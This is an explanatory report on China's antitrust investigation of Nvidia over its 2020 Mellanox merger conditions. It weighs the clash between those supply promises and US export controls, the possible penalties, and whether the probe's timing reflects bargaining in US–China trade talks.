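# China's antitrust probe of Nvidia's Mellanox purchase as leverage in the US–China chip dispute

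## What did Nvidia promise China in order to buy Mellanox?

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which reviews mergers and enforces antitrust law, is investigating Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips. The case concerns promises Nvidia made in April 2020 to win Chinese approval to buy Mellanox Technologies, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. SAMR opened the investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, but had published no final decision by early December 2026.

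According to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025), SAMR said that Nvidia had violated both China's Anti-Monopoly Law and the agency's own 2020 decision on Mellanox. An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq explains that the question is whether Nvidia kept to its merger conditions, which are promises that a regulator requires before it approves a merger and that can remain binding long after the deal closes. The legality of the merger itself is not at issue.

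### Mellanox and the Chinese veto

Mellanox made the equipment that connected computers containing Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a large AI model takes more arithmetic than any one processor can do in a reasonable time, so engineers split the work across thousands of GPUs, which have to keep exchanging partial results. Slow links leave these expensive chips idle. The purchase brought Nvidia the Spectrum switches for Ethernet, the ordinary data-centre standard; the Quantum switches for InfiniBand, a faster standard common in supercomputers; and the BlueField processors, which take over side jobs such as encrypting traffic (SiliconANGLE, 2025). All of them go into the DGX SuperPOD, Nvidia's system for joining many GPU machines into one cluster. *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) describes this technology as central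 to Nvidia's data-centre business.

Good links between chips also partly make up for slower chips, which matters a great deal to buyers who cannot get the fastest ones. China Money Network's *Nvidia’s China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, whose technical report describes lower-grade Nvidia chips connected by high-speed Mellanox equipment.

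Nvidia announced the $6.9 billion purchase on 11 March 2019. US authorities cleared it without conditions, as Bera reported for Reuters. The European Commission did the same in December 2019, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *NVIDIA Receives Unconditional Phase 1 Clearance for Mellanox Acquisition* (2019). The deal then still needed approval from China.

A Chinese agency could review an American company's purchase of an Israeli one because merger control depends on where companies sell. In *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*, a Global Times report on the opening of the probe (Ni, 2024), the lawyer Wei Shilin explains that foreign companies must notify the Chinese regulator of a merger if their sales in China and worldwide pass set thresholds, and that the regulator may approve or refuse it. China accounted for $372 million of Mellanox's $1.3 billion revenue in 2019, or more than a quarter, according to China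 Money Network. Going ahead without approval would have put those sales at risk, along with Nvidia's own sales in China. Nvidia also had the recent example of Qualcomm, another US chip designer, which gave up its purchase of the Dutch firm NXP in 2018 after waiting for Chinese approval that never came.

*Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), an analysis of the decision by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a review that took almost a year. The companies notified SAMR in April 2019, but SAMR didn't formally accept the filing until August. In February 2020, shortly before the last phase of the review was due to end, they withdrew the filing and resubmitted it, which restarted the review period. Their merger agreement would lapse on 10 June 2020. They sent SAMR a final draft of their promises on 10 April, and SAMR approved the deal six days later. Latham & Watkins (2020), the law firm that advised Mellanox,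 announced the deal's completion on 28 April.

US export controls forbid the sale of certain goods, software and technology abroad, or require a government licence for it. In May 2019, two months after Nvidia announced the purchase, the US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The US did not impose controls on advanced AI chips as a class until October 2022, but Mellanox's Chinese customers could already see in 2019 that the US might restrict their supplies if Mellanox became American-owned.

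### The five published conditions

SAMR's stated worry was about power across neighbouring markets. Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete with each other, so the merger removed no rival. SAMR feared instead that a company dominant in two products that customers use together could use its hold on one to push rivals out of the other. Akin Gump reports the market shares on which SAMR based this:

| Market | Leading firm | Share worldwide | Share in China |
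|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Specialised network equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

According to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026), SAMR feared that the merged company could force customers to buy GPUs and networking together, refuse to supply them, make its products work badly with rivals' equipment, or exploit rivals' secrets. These concerns are plausible given the companies' market shares, though US and EU regulators reviewed the same companies and imposed no conditions.

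SAMR attached seven conditions and published five. The first, as Ni quotes the notice, bars Nvidia from forcing Chinese customers to buy its GPU accelerators and Mellanox's network equipment together, hindering them from buying or using either one alone, or giving those who do so worse service, prices or software functions.

The second condition is the one that matters most for the later dispute. Nvidia must continue to supply the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Antitrust lawyers shorten this to FRAND, and the phrase is vaguer than it sounds. Bai, Man and Yan (2022), in *An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China*, compared the seven SAMR merger decisions since 2020 that used it, six of them in the semiconductor industry, and found that it generally amounts to an order to keep supplying, with four parts:

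- the company honours its existing contracts;
- it does not discriminate between customers on price, delivery time or after-sales service;
- it keeps service at least as good as before the merger;
- it does not refuse, restrict or delay supply.

Bai and colleagues note two decisions whose published text departs from this pattern, but Nvidia's is not one of them. So its conduct is judged partly against how it treated Chinese customers before and partly by comparing how it treats different customers. Read literally, the ban on restricting supply makes little allowance for a seller whose own government tells it to stop selling.

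Nvidia's supply promise also contained a term that SAMR had never imposed before. Nvidia must give customers, distributors and equipment makers the opportunity to buy and stockpile GPU accelerators and Mellanox network equipment, up to a year's worth according to Bai and colleagues. This has no obvious connection to bundling. In May 2020, Akin Gump's lawyers thought SAMR meant it partly as insurance against tighter US export restrictions, since a customer with a year of stock could keep operating for a while after a sudden ban. SAMR has not confirmed this reading, but the firm published it more than two years before Washington restricted AI chips, so it was not based on hindsight.

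The third condition requires Nvidia to keep its GPUs compatible with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment compatible with other companies' accelerators.

The fourth condition, which looks minor, requires Nvidia to keep Mellanox's open-source commitment for point-to-point communication software, which moves data from one processor to another, and collective communication software, which combines data from many processors at once. Akin Gump again thinks export controls were at least part of the reason. This is plausible because US rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download, so Chinese engineers could keep using and adapting the code even if Washington cut off the hardware.

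The fifth condition protects rivals' information. A company that makes a competing GPU has to share technical details with Mellanox so that the two products work together, and after the merger Nvidia would hold those details. SAMR required confidentiality agreements, separate storage and staff training. It also required Nvidia to keep its GPU and networking teams apart. Akin Gump thinks this comes close to requiring Nvidia to run Mellanox as a separate business.

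No exception for export laws appears in the detailed summaries of the published terms. Akin Gump's lawyers raised US export restrictions in connection with two of the terms, so they would have had good reason to mention an exemption if they had seen one. One of the two unpublished conditions could contain an exception, although it would be strange to keep that secret. Nvidia's own filings, as China Money Network describes them, include both a duty to keep supplying GPU accelerators under the Chinese agreement and a duty to follow "applicable U.S. export controls", without specifying which takes precedence.

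Checking whether a company obeys promises like these is difficult. Bai and colleagues point out that SAMR relies on monitoring trustees, usually law or accounting firms, which are poorly placed to judge whether contract terms for semiconductors are reasonable, and that SAMR itself lacks the expertise and staff. The European Commission has offered customers fast-track dispute procedures and arbitration in similar cases, but China has no such formal route. SAMR therefore has a good deal of discretion over how to interpret the promises and when to check compliance.

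### Six years, and then until SAMR agrees

The conditions do not expire automatically, and Nvidia had to wait six years before it could ask SAMR to remove them. That was longer than usual, since Akin Gump counted 21 conditional approvals over the previous five years and all but three ran for two to five years. SAMR explained that newcomers to this industry need a lot of time and money for research and trial production.

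The six years ended in April 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters story of 3 December 2026, confirms that Nvidia has been eligible since then to apply to have the conditions lifted, and that they bind until SAMR formally lifts them. Neither that story nor EconoTimes' account four days later mentions an application. Filing one now would be awkward, because SAMR would decide it by assessing competition in the market while pursuing an open case alleging that Nvidia broke those conditions. SAMR can thus keep the obligations in force for as long as it likes. Whatever the outcome of the investigation, this gives it some leverage, meaning the bargaining value of being able to make a measure harsher or offer to drop it.

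### The promise about US technology

SAMR withheld the text of the last two conditions as confidential. Akin Gump knew of no earlier Chinese merger decision with redactions. It guessed that the reason was national security, because some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military ties. It also reported an unconfirmed rumour that the two companies had to keep their research and development separate.

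On 2 December 2026, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a sworn interview to the leaders of two U.S. House committees. The committees published the transcript five days later with the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). According to the Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), Teter said that Chinese regulators had threatened to block the deal and that Nvidia had agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States. He said this was because the Chinese side did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" such that Chinese customers "couldn't continue to access that technology".

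John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, had described the same testimony on the day of the interview. In the committee's statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), he accused Nvidia of a "secret agreement" with China's ruling Communist Party, under which the company would not "onshore critical technology" to America. The substance overlaps with Teter's account, but the wording is Moolenaar's own. Teter was talking about terms that an antitrust regulator set for a merger, and about technology that came from an Israeli company, whereas "onshore" suggests that Nvidia agreed to keep production out of America. China Money Network presents Moolenaar's phrase as the language of the provision, then cites trade experts who interpret it as a promise not to move production out of Israel. Nobody outside Nvidia and the Chinese government appears to have published the text.

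Only the content of two of the seven conditions was secret, although CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) applies the word to the 2020 arrangement as a whole. SAMR published the other five on its website on the day of the approval, and Caixin Global (2020) reported two days later that the remaining two were confidential. CBS also reports that the arrangement helped state-controlled Chinese companies get around US export controls, but this claim has even weaker support. China Money Network, retelling the CBS investigation, describes a Chinese company that in May 2024 disclosed a cluster of about 1,000 H800 chips, an Nvidia model made less powerful for the Chinese market, on a Mellanox network. Washington had banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023, but the company's filings do not show whether it got the chips before or after the ban.

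The promise is probably one of the two confidential conditions, but no public document proves it. Associated Press describes the concession as "redacted in documents" and says Nvidia gave it to get the deal approved, and SAMR's decision has exactly two redacted terms. But Reuters could not establish the link on 3 December, before the transcript was released, and EconoTimes still wrote of a "separate agreement" on the day of the release. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters. If the promise is one of the two conditions, the other remains unknown.

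China seems to have wanted to keep Mellanox's technology beyond the reach of US export law. Teter comes close to saying so outright, and this motive fits the stockpiling term and the Huawei listing. But the evidence comes from only one side, since Teter was describing what he understood Chinese officials to want.

It is more doubtful whether the promise could have achieved that aim. Akin Gump's *Reminder Regarding the Jurisdictional Reach and Limits of U.S. Export Control* (2020) noted a few months later, when Nvidia's bid for the British chip designer Arm raised similar questions, that the reach of these rules is easy to get wrong. US controls cover goods in or from the United States. They also cover some foreign-made goods, if these contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or software, or if their makers relied on certain American technology or tools. American ownership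 alone does not bring a foreign-made product under the rules. Keeping design and production in Israel could therefore have left some Mellanox equipment outside US control in 2020, while moving to California would have brought the technology under it. But the protection was never complete, since some of Mellanox's technology may already have been American. Cleary Gottlieb, which represented Nvidia in Brussels, called the company an "Israeli-American" supplier. In October 2022, Washington also extended the rules for foreign-made products to advanced computing chips and goods destined for Chinese supercomputers.

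The published supply condition lists Nvidia's GPUs alongside Mellanox's equipment. The promise could not protect China's supply of GPUs either, because Nvidia develops them in the United States, which made them subject to US export law from the start.

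## How could obeying US export controls break Chinese antitrust law?

SAMR gave almost no reasons when it announced its preliminary finding on 15 September 2025. Associated Press' *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (2025) describes a one-sentence statement in which SAMR promised "further investigation" and mentioned no punishment. SAMR named the Anti-Monopoly Law and its own 2020 decision but, as Calcalist's *China rules Nvidia violated antitrust law in Mellanox case* notes, didn't specify how Nvidia had broken the law.

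The usual explanation of the finding comes from Nvidia. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) writes that US export controls required it to offer "degraded products" in China. According to Nvidia, the regulators found that this "discriminated unfairly against customers in the China market" and therefore broke the terms of the Mellanox approval. Nvidia writes that the regulators "published" this finding, but news agencies' reports of the announcement don't include the reasoning. Nvidia may have learned it from officials during the investigation.

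Nvidia's account is probably accurate. Weeks before the finding, Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials were asking whether complying with US export controls discriminated against Chinese customers. Nvidia also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors. But it opposes the controls and benefits from appearing to be punished for obeying the law. SAMR may also have complaints that Nvidia leaves out.

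All About Industries' *Nvidia Becomes a Pawn in the "Chip War"* quotes SAMR itself as accusing Nvidia of having "repeatedly halted the delivery of several GPU accelerators" while citing US controls. That quotation is hard to reconcile with SAMR's one-sentence statement, so it is weak confirmation of the agency's reasons. It also describes refusing to supply a product, which is a different offence from supplying a worse one.

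### The argument step by step

If Nvidia's account is right, SAMR's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. In April 2020 Nvidia promised to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, without refusing or restricting supply.
2. In August 2022 the US government required licences for exports to China of the A100 and H100, Nvidia's best data-centre processors at the time.
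3. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, reduced-performance chips that stayed within the US limits. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, a handicap in large clusters.
4. In October 2023 Washington extended the licence requirement to the A800 and H800. Nvidia then released another set of modified chips, as Calcalist recounts. The best known, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's computing speed, though more memory.
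5. Customers in the United States could still buy the full versions. Chinese customers therefore got worse products from the same seller, which SAMR counts as unequal treatment.

The last step is the one in dispute. Nvidia doesn't deny that it sold weaker chips in China.

### Does the promise reach that far?

Bai and colleagues record that the promise covers processors as well as network equipment, along with related software and accessories. A breach is hardest to identify in the networking business. In August 2026 Nvidia still said that Washington "may" impose controls on its networking products. The existing controls did cover complete servers containing Mellanox parts, according to Heise's *China: Antitrust authority accuses Nvidia of violating merger conditions*, but Nvidia could apparently sell most of the network equipment separately.

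It is less clear that selling a weaker chip counts as discrimination. According to Bai and colleagues' summary, SAMR's conditions for the Mellanox purchase forbid unequal treatment in price, delivery and after-sales service, but performance is not listed. SAMR's conditions for Cisco's purchase of the optical component maker Acacia, approved nine months later, also list quality and technical specifications. This difference helps Nvidia a little, but SAMR may just have improved its drafting, and the Mellanox conditions also forbid "other unreasonable terms", which could be read broadly.

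Showing discrimination also requires comparing customers. Bai and colleagues explain that SAMR expects similar terms for customers in equivalent conditions, but they don't say whether a buyer in Shanghai should be compared with one in California. If SAMR compares Chinese customers only with each other, it will find that they all faced the same restrictions. If it compares them with customers abroad, Nvidia can reply that customers it can't legally sell an H100 to are not in equivalent conditions to those it can.

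SAMR could make the simpler argument that Nvidia broke its promise not to refuse or restrict supply when it stopped selling the A100 and H100 to China. This argument requires no comparison between customers, and it matches the accusation that All About Industries attributes to SAMR.

The US law firm Miller Shah, in its blog post *Nvidia Antitrust Violation Finding in China Signals Rising Global Enforcement Risks*, describes the conditions as a way to stop Nvidia from using Mellanox's InfiniBand equipment to shut out Chinese rivals. Nvidia's best answer is that obeying US controls had the opposite effect, because it removed a strong competitor from the market in which Chinese chip designers were trying to grow.

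But SAMR can reply that its merger conditions were never only about rivals. Bai and colleagues think the agency may also use supply promises to prevent harm to national economic development. Akin Gump suggested in 2020 that the stockpiling term anticipated tighter US restrictions. If so, Nvidia knew the risk, accepted the term anyway and got a very profitable merger in return. A December 2024 commentary in Asia Times dismissed the general antitrust charge as retaliation, but said the alleged breach of the merger agreement "may hold water".

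If obeying US export controls breaks Nvidia's promise, then AMD, Nvidia's main US rival in AI processors, has presumably broken a very similar one. SAMR attached that promise to AMD's purchase of the chip designer Xilinx in January 2022. As Bai and colleagues record, AMD may not refuse or restrict supplies of GPU accelerators to China either. AMD has to obey the same export controls and also designed a weaker AI chip for China. Yet the law firm Slaughter and May's *A Look Back at the Year of the Snake* (2026), which reviews China's antitrust cases against foreign companies over the previous year, mentions none against AMD.

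### Could Nvidia have obeyed both governments?

Nvidia could not have fully met both duties for its best chips after August 2022 unless Washington granted licences. TBPN Digest's *China hits Nvidia with antitrust violation tied to Mellanox acquisition* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, attributes this view to antitrust lawyers familiar with the case. Letting customers stockpile chips before the ban would have helped only until the stock ran out. Nvidia also had to wait until April 2026 to ask SAMR to lift the promise.

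Nvidia supplied China with as much as US law allowed by selling it reduced-performance chips, but those sales also created the evidence of unequal treatment. If it had sold nothing, it would have avoided that charge but faced a much clearer one of refusing to supply.

SAMR's best case is probably to accept that Nvidia had to obey US law and ask whether it did everything else it could to supply China. Nvidia reports that Chinese regulators asked about its "efforts to supply the China market". SAMR could examine whether Nvidia applied for every available licence, offered customers a year's stock while that was still legal, and kept up service for chips already sold. A failure on any of these would break the promise without SAMR having to claim that Nvidia should have broken American law. No public evidence shows such a failure, but SAMR has not published any evidence. It did spend months interviewing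 people and collecting legal opinions, according to unnamed sources in *China rules that Nvidia violated its antitrust laws*.

No Chinese court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whether a foreign government's orders excuse a breach of merger conditions. But China has supported a similar defence abroad, in a US price-fixing case over vitamin C. Chinese manufacturers argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate export prices. China's commerce ministry backed them in court, and a US appeals court ruled in their favour in 2021.

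China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant companies from refusing a sale or treating equal customers differently "without justifiable reason", and a legal ban in the seller's home country might be such a reason. But the published summaries of Nvidia's supply promise contain no such exception. A month later, SAMR did include a similar exception in its conditions for the German car-parts maker ZF's purchase of Wabco, letting the company reject some customer requests if it had a valid justification. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is worse for Nvidia, because it forbids organisations from carrying out foreign governments' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. SAMR has not publicly invoked that law against Nvidia, but a Chinese court would find it awkward to accept compliance with such a measure as an excuse.

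Nvidia's position is much stronger for the period since August 2025. According to the company's quarterly report, the Chinese government has since restricted sales of chips that Washington had licensed.

### What SAMR could impose

Until 2022 the fine for an unlawful merger could not exceed 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The amended Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 1 August 2022, allows fines of up to 10% of the previous year's sales if the merger restricts competition or may do so, and up to 5 million yuan if it doesn't. SAMR can multiply the fine by two to five for particularly serious violations. Global Times' *China’s top market regulator launches probe into Nvidia* reports that SAMR concluded in 2020 that the merger restricted competition or might do so, so SAMR can probably use the higher limit here.

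Calcalist and some other outlets give a range of 1% to 10% for the fine. The 1% minimum comes from the articles on cartels and abuse of market power, while the article on mergers sets no minimum. SAMR has not said publicly which article it is using.

The merger took place under the old law, but Chinese penalties generally follow the law in force when the violation happened. The US government told Nvidia about the export limits on the A100 and H100 on 26 August 2022, less than four weeks after the amendment took effect, so all the conduct that Nvidia describes falls under the new law. Nvidia could object that the article punishes companies for carrying out a merger unlawfully, and that it carried out this one in April 2020. SAMR would presumably answer that the conditions still bind Nvidia and that each later breach counts as a violation. SAMR's argument seems stronger, though no published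 decision in this case settles the question.

The statute refers to the previous year's sales without specifying where. Past practice supports counting only sales in China, though TBPN Digest assumes worldwide revenue. Caixin Global's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) applies the 10% to sales in China, citing the 2015 fine on Qualcomm, which Chinese authorities based on its sales there.

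The choice between worldwide and Chinese revenue makes a large difference. Nvidia reported worldwide revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026, up 65% from the year before. Calcalist reported China revenue of $17 billion, but that figure is for the year to January 2025, so it is only an approximation here.

| Base for the fine | Revenue | 10% | Five times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, year to January 2025 | $17 billion | $1.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
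| Worldwide, year to January 2025 | about $131 billion | about $13 billion | about $65 billion |
| Worldwide, year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $21.6 billion | $108 billion |

Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the three months to July 2026. At that pace, a $1.7 billion fine equals less than two days' revenue, and the fivefold fine about eight days'. The limit based on Chinese sales may also be falling while SAMR waits, since Nvidia says it is now "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre processors in China.

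Orders about how Nvidia runs its business could hurt more. The statute lets SAMR order a company to sell shares or assets, transfer a business, or otherwise restore the situation before the merger. Nvidia warns investors of possible "restrictions or other orders regarding our networking business". Slaughter and May describe a recent domestic precedent, in which SAMR called in a merger of two drug companies almost six years after it closed and ordered them to undo it. But SAMR had never reviewed that merger before, while it had approved Nvidia's. Both drug companies were also within SAMR's reach. To split an American company from its Israeli division, SAMR would have to rely on the threat of closing the Chinese market.

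A limit on networking sales within China is more realistic. Globes' *China alleges Nvidia violated antitrust laws in buying Mellanox* describes the former Mellanox business as Nvidia's fastest-growing and its second-largest source of revenue. Networking brought in about $7.3 billion worldwide in the three months to July 2025, so a $1.7 billion fine would equal about three weeks of sales. SAMR could directly block only the sales in China. If Chinese customers accounted for a tenth of the total, for example, a ban would cost Nvidia about $2.9 billion in sales a year at the 2025 pace, and it could last for years, while Nvidia would pay a fine only once. The ban would also affect one of the few data-centre businesses that US controls have largely left open to Nvidia in China.

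As long as SAMR leaves the Nvidia case open, it can still choose a small fine, a large one, orders on networking or no penalty. A final decision would have to identify the violation and choose a penalty, and Nvidia could then challenge it through an administrative appeal or in court. The decision would also show AMD and other chip companies that made similar promises how SAMR interprets those promises, which could force the agency either to pursue those companies or to explain why not. Slaughter and May observe that SAMR tends to announce important steps in cases against foreign companies without explaining their legal basis in detail. It suspended its investigation of the US chemicals company DuPont without giving a public reason.

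## Does the timing show that the probe is used for bargaining?

SAMR has acted publicly against Nvidia twice, opening the investigation on 9 December 2024 and announcing its preliminary finding on 15 September 2025. Both actions came within a week of new US restrictions on Chinese technology companies, and the finding came during trade talks. The White House then said China would end such cases as part of a truce, but a year later the Nvidia case was still open.

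The timing looks a lot like bargaining, but it doesn't prove much on its own, because the two governments took so many steps against each other in this period that almost any date would fall close to one of them.

### December 2024: a week after new US controls

On 2 December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI processors depend on. It also added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals chipmakers need. As Lim reported in *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’* (2024), state-backed associations representing more than 6,000 companies also urged Chinese firms to buy local chips, alleging that American ones were no longer safe. SAMR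 opened the Nvidia case six days after the metals ban.

The sequence fits retaliation. The US package dealt mainly with memory and equipment and did not worsen Nvidia's alleged breach, since the limits on Nvidia's best processors dated from August 2022. If SAMR's main concern was the supply promise, it had grounds for a case more than two years before it opened one. SAMR is short of staff and may have needed time to build an untried theory, but neither factor explains why it opened the case that particular week.

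The probe also came a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election and shortly before he was due to take office on 20 January. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the consulting firm Trivium China, told Lim that Beijing was "trying to collect bargaining chips before Trump comes into the White House". On this view, the Biden package gave China an occasion to act, but the pressure was meant for the next administration. That makes some sense, because the Biden administration had only six weeks left and little time to negotiate.

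The probe was also a milder response than the metals ban, which cut off supplies at once. Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5% on the day, wiping out some $89 billion of market value, but the company could keep selling as before.

### September 2025: a finding during the Madrid talks

The dates are even closer together in September 2025:

- **Friday 12 September:** The US Commerce Department added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List.
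- **Saturday 13 September:** China's commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation, which examines whether foreign firms sell too cheaply, into US analogue chips. These are simple chips that handle signals such as sound and voltage. According to Associated Press, the ministry also began a separate inquiry into whether US measures discriminate against China's chip industry.
- **Sunday 14 September:** Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, began their fourth round of trade talks, in Madrid. They met for almost six hours that day, as Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported.
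- **Monday 15 September:** SAMR announced its preliminary finding against Nvidia as the second day of talks got under way.

Kahn (2025) notes in *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* that a US–China tariff truce dating from May would expire in November unless the two sides extended it again.

SAMR announced its finding during the Madrid talks, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence that somebody chose the date deliberately. About 200 weekdays passed between the opening of the case and the finding. Bessent and He held talks on only five of them, in London, Stockholm and Madrid, since their Geneva meeting fell on a weekend. If SAMR had picked a weekday at random, it would have had roughly a one in forty chance of picking a day with talks. The chance of some suspicious coincidence was a good deal higher, because people would also have noticed a finding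 on the eve of talks or just after a new US restriction.

Bessent said that the two sides had discussed "the poor timing" of the announcement during their talks in Madrid, according to a Reuters story in Air Freight News. The talks still produced a framework agreement on the ownership of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

The most direct evidence of motive is a report that SAMR reached its finding weeks before announcing it. According to Engadget's *China says NVIDIA's Mellanox acquisition violated antitrust law*, sources told the "Financial Post" that the regulator held back its statement to give Chinese officials more leverage in Madrid. Digital Watch's *China’s market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law* credits the same claim to the Financial Times, which is probably the correct source. The two pages almost certainly retell one article, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations.

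If the report is true, SAMR had already reached its finding before the Entity List additions of 12 September, though it could still have released the finding in response to them. The report also doesn't show whether the finding was legally sound, since an agency can do honest legal work and then let trade negotiators choose when it publishes the result.

Caution is warranted because the sources are anonymous, and people who know when SAMR finished its work may not know why it waited. Still, the delay itself is plausible because the theory behind the finding was not new in September. Nvidia had already disclosed in its 2025 filings that Chinese regulators were investigating whether obeying US export controls discriminated against Chinese customers.

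### A truce, and two accounts of it

Both governments escalated after Madrid. On 29 September the United States announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. On 9 October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that are very hard to replace in magnets, motors and electronics. Negotiators then worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

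The White House published its account of the deal on 1 November in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*. It states that China will "terminate" its investigations of American firms that make or supply chips, including antitrust and anti-dumping cases. The fact sheet doesn't name Nvidia, but a case against the largest US chip designer almost certainly fits that description. Ending "Chinese retaliation against U.S. semiconductor manufacturers" and other big American companies is one of four achievements listed at the top of the document.

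China's account is much vaguer. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, reported that the two sides had reached consensus on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises". MOFCOM doesn't identify the companies or their country, so the phrase could include American cases against Chinese firms. "Handling" also doesn't have to mean closing a case, since SAMR could suspend the Nvidia case or settle it for a modest fine.

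Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025) dates MOFCOM's version to 30 October, two days before the White House published its own, so it wasn't a rebuttal. The difference between the two versions may just reflect two governments describing an oral understanding to different audiences. But it left China free to keep the case open without breaking any public promise of its own. Even the American text gives no deadline for ending the cases.

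Thirteen months later, SAMR hadn't visibly ended the Nvidia probe. In August 2026 Nvidia was still warning investors about what could happen "if regulators conclude" that it broke its Mellanox promises, and the warning doesn't mention the White House's announcement. On 3 December 2026 Stan reported that SAMR had yet to publish its final conclusions. SAMR's staff may have stopped working on the case without closing it, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. But SAMR announced that it had suspended its investigation of DuPont, so a formal suspension of the Nvidia probe would probably have become public too.

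The two presidents met twice more by the end of September 2026, but neither meeting brought announced progress on the case. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, MOFCOM listed new boards to discuss trade and investment, steps on farm goods, and Chinese purchases of American aircraft, but did not mention antitrust. It said both sides would "continue to implement the outcomes of previous consultations", which would include the "individual cases" if China still considered itself bound to act on them.

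Xi's visit to Washington in September resulted in tariff cuts, a dialogue on AI and a two-month extension of the truce, which had been due to end on 10 November, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). China put its side of the extension into effect on 9 November, as AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

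Bessent complained in September about China's record on its promises, but ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that his complaint was about farm goods. He said China was buying the promised 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other products. American officials may have raised the Nvidia case in private, regarded it as dormant, or not cared very much about it.

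### What each explanation predicts

There are four main explanations of the case, and they predict different things about how it should have gone.

| Explanation | Opening | Pace | Announcement | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Soon after a US restriction | Fast enough to hurt | Soon after another restriction, with a penalty | When Washington backs down |
| A concession held in reserve | Before negotiations | Slow, with the outcome left open | Around talks, without a penalty | In return for something |
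| A signal to Washington | When Washington is paying attention | Unimportant | At a visible moment | Unimportant |
| Ordinary enforcement | When SAMR learns of a breach | As fast as the legal work allows | When the work is done | A reasoned decision, whatever the state of the talks |

The White House calls the whole group of cases retaliation. Zhengyuan Bo of the research company Plenum took a similar view of the September finding, telling Reuters that it was probably part of a "counterpunch". Retaliation fits both dates well, but it is a weaker explanation for what followed, since SAMR has imposed no penalty and has kept the case going through a truce in which Washington withdrew or suspended several measures. The September finding also came only weeks after the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China, an odd time to punish Nvidia for the controls.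 China may have been responding to the Entity List additions instead.

Kahn reports that observers largely took the finding as a show of official displeasure with US export controls. MLex's *China announces escalation of Nvidia probe during US trade talks in Spain* (2025) also describes perceptions of a "strategic signal", and notes that SAMR had moved from "suspected" violations to stating that Nvidia "violated" the law. A signalling motive explains why SAMR would announce a finding with no penalty and few reasons. But almost any outcome is compatible with this theory, because a signal has its effect on the day it is sent and the theory predicts nothing about the fifteen months since.

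The bargaining explanation fits more of the dates. Bao's comment supports it for the opening of the probe, and the Financial Times' sources support it for the announcement. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the advisory firm GreenPoint told Reuters in September 2025 that both sides appeared to be "building leverage to negotiate from a more favorable position". The truce is the strongest evidence. MOFCOM confirmed that trade negotiators had reached an understanding about "individual cases", and governments don't usually discuss cases at trade talks if they regard them as purely legal matters.

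The fact that the case is still open fits this view less well. If China traded the case away in Busan, it should have closed it. China may never have promised as much as the White House said, or it may be keeping the case open because the truce is so short. The two governments are now extending the truce by two months at a time, and the China Briefing article *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) describes the resulting clarity for businesses as "short-lived". Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, because its supporters could just as easily have cited a closed case as proof. A better test would be whether China publishes a fully reasoned decision with a heavy fine during a quiet period in the dispute. Such a decision would count against bargaining, but China has not published one.

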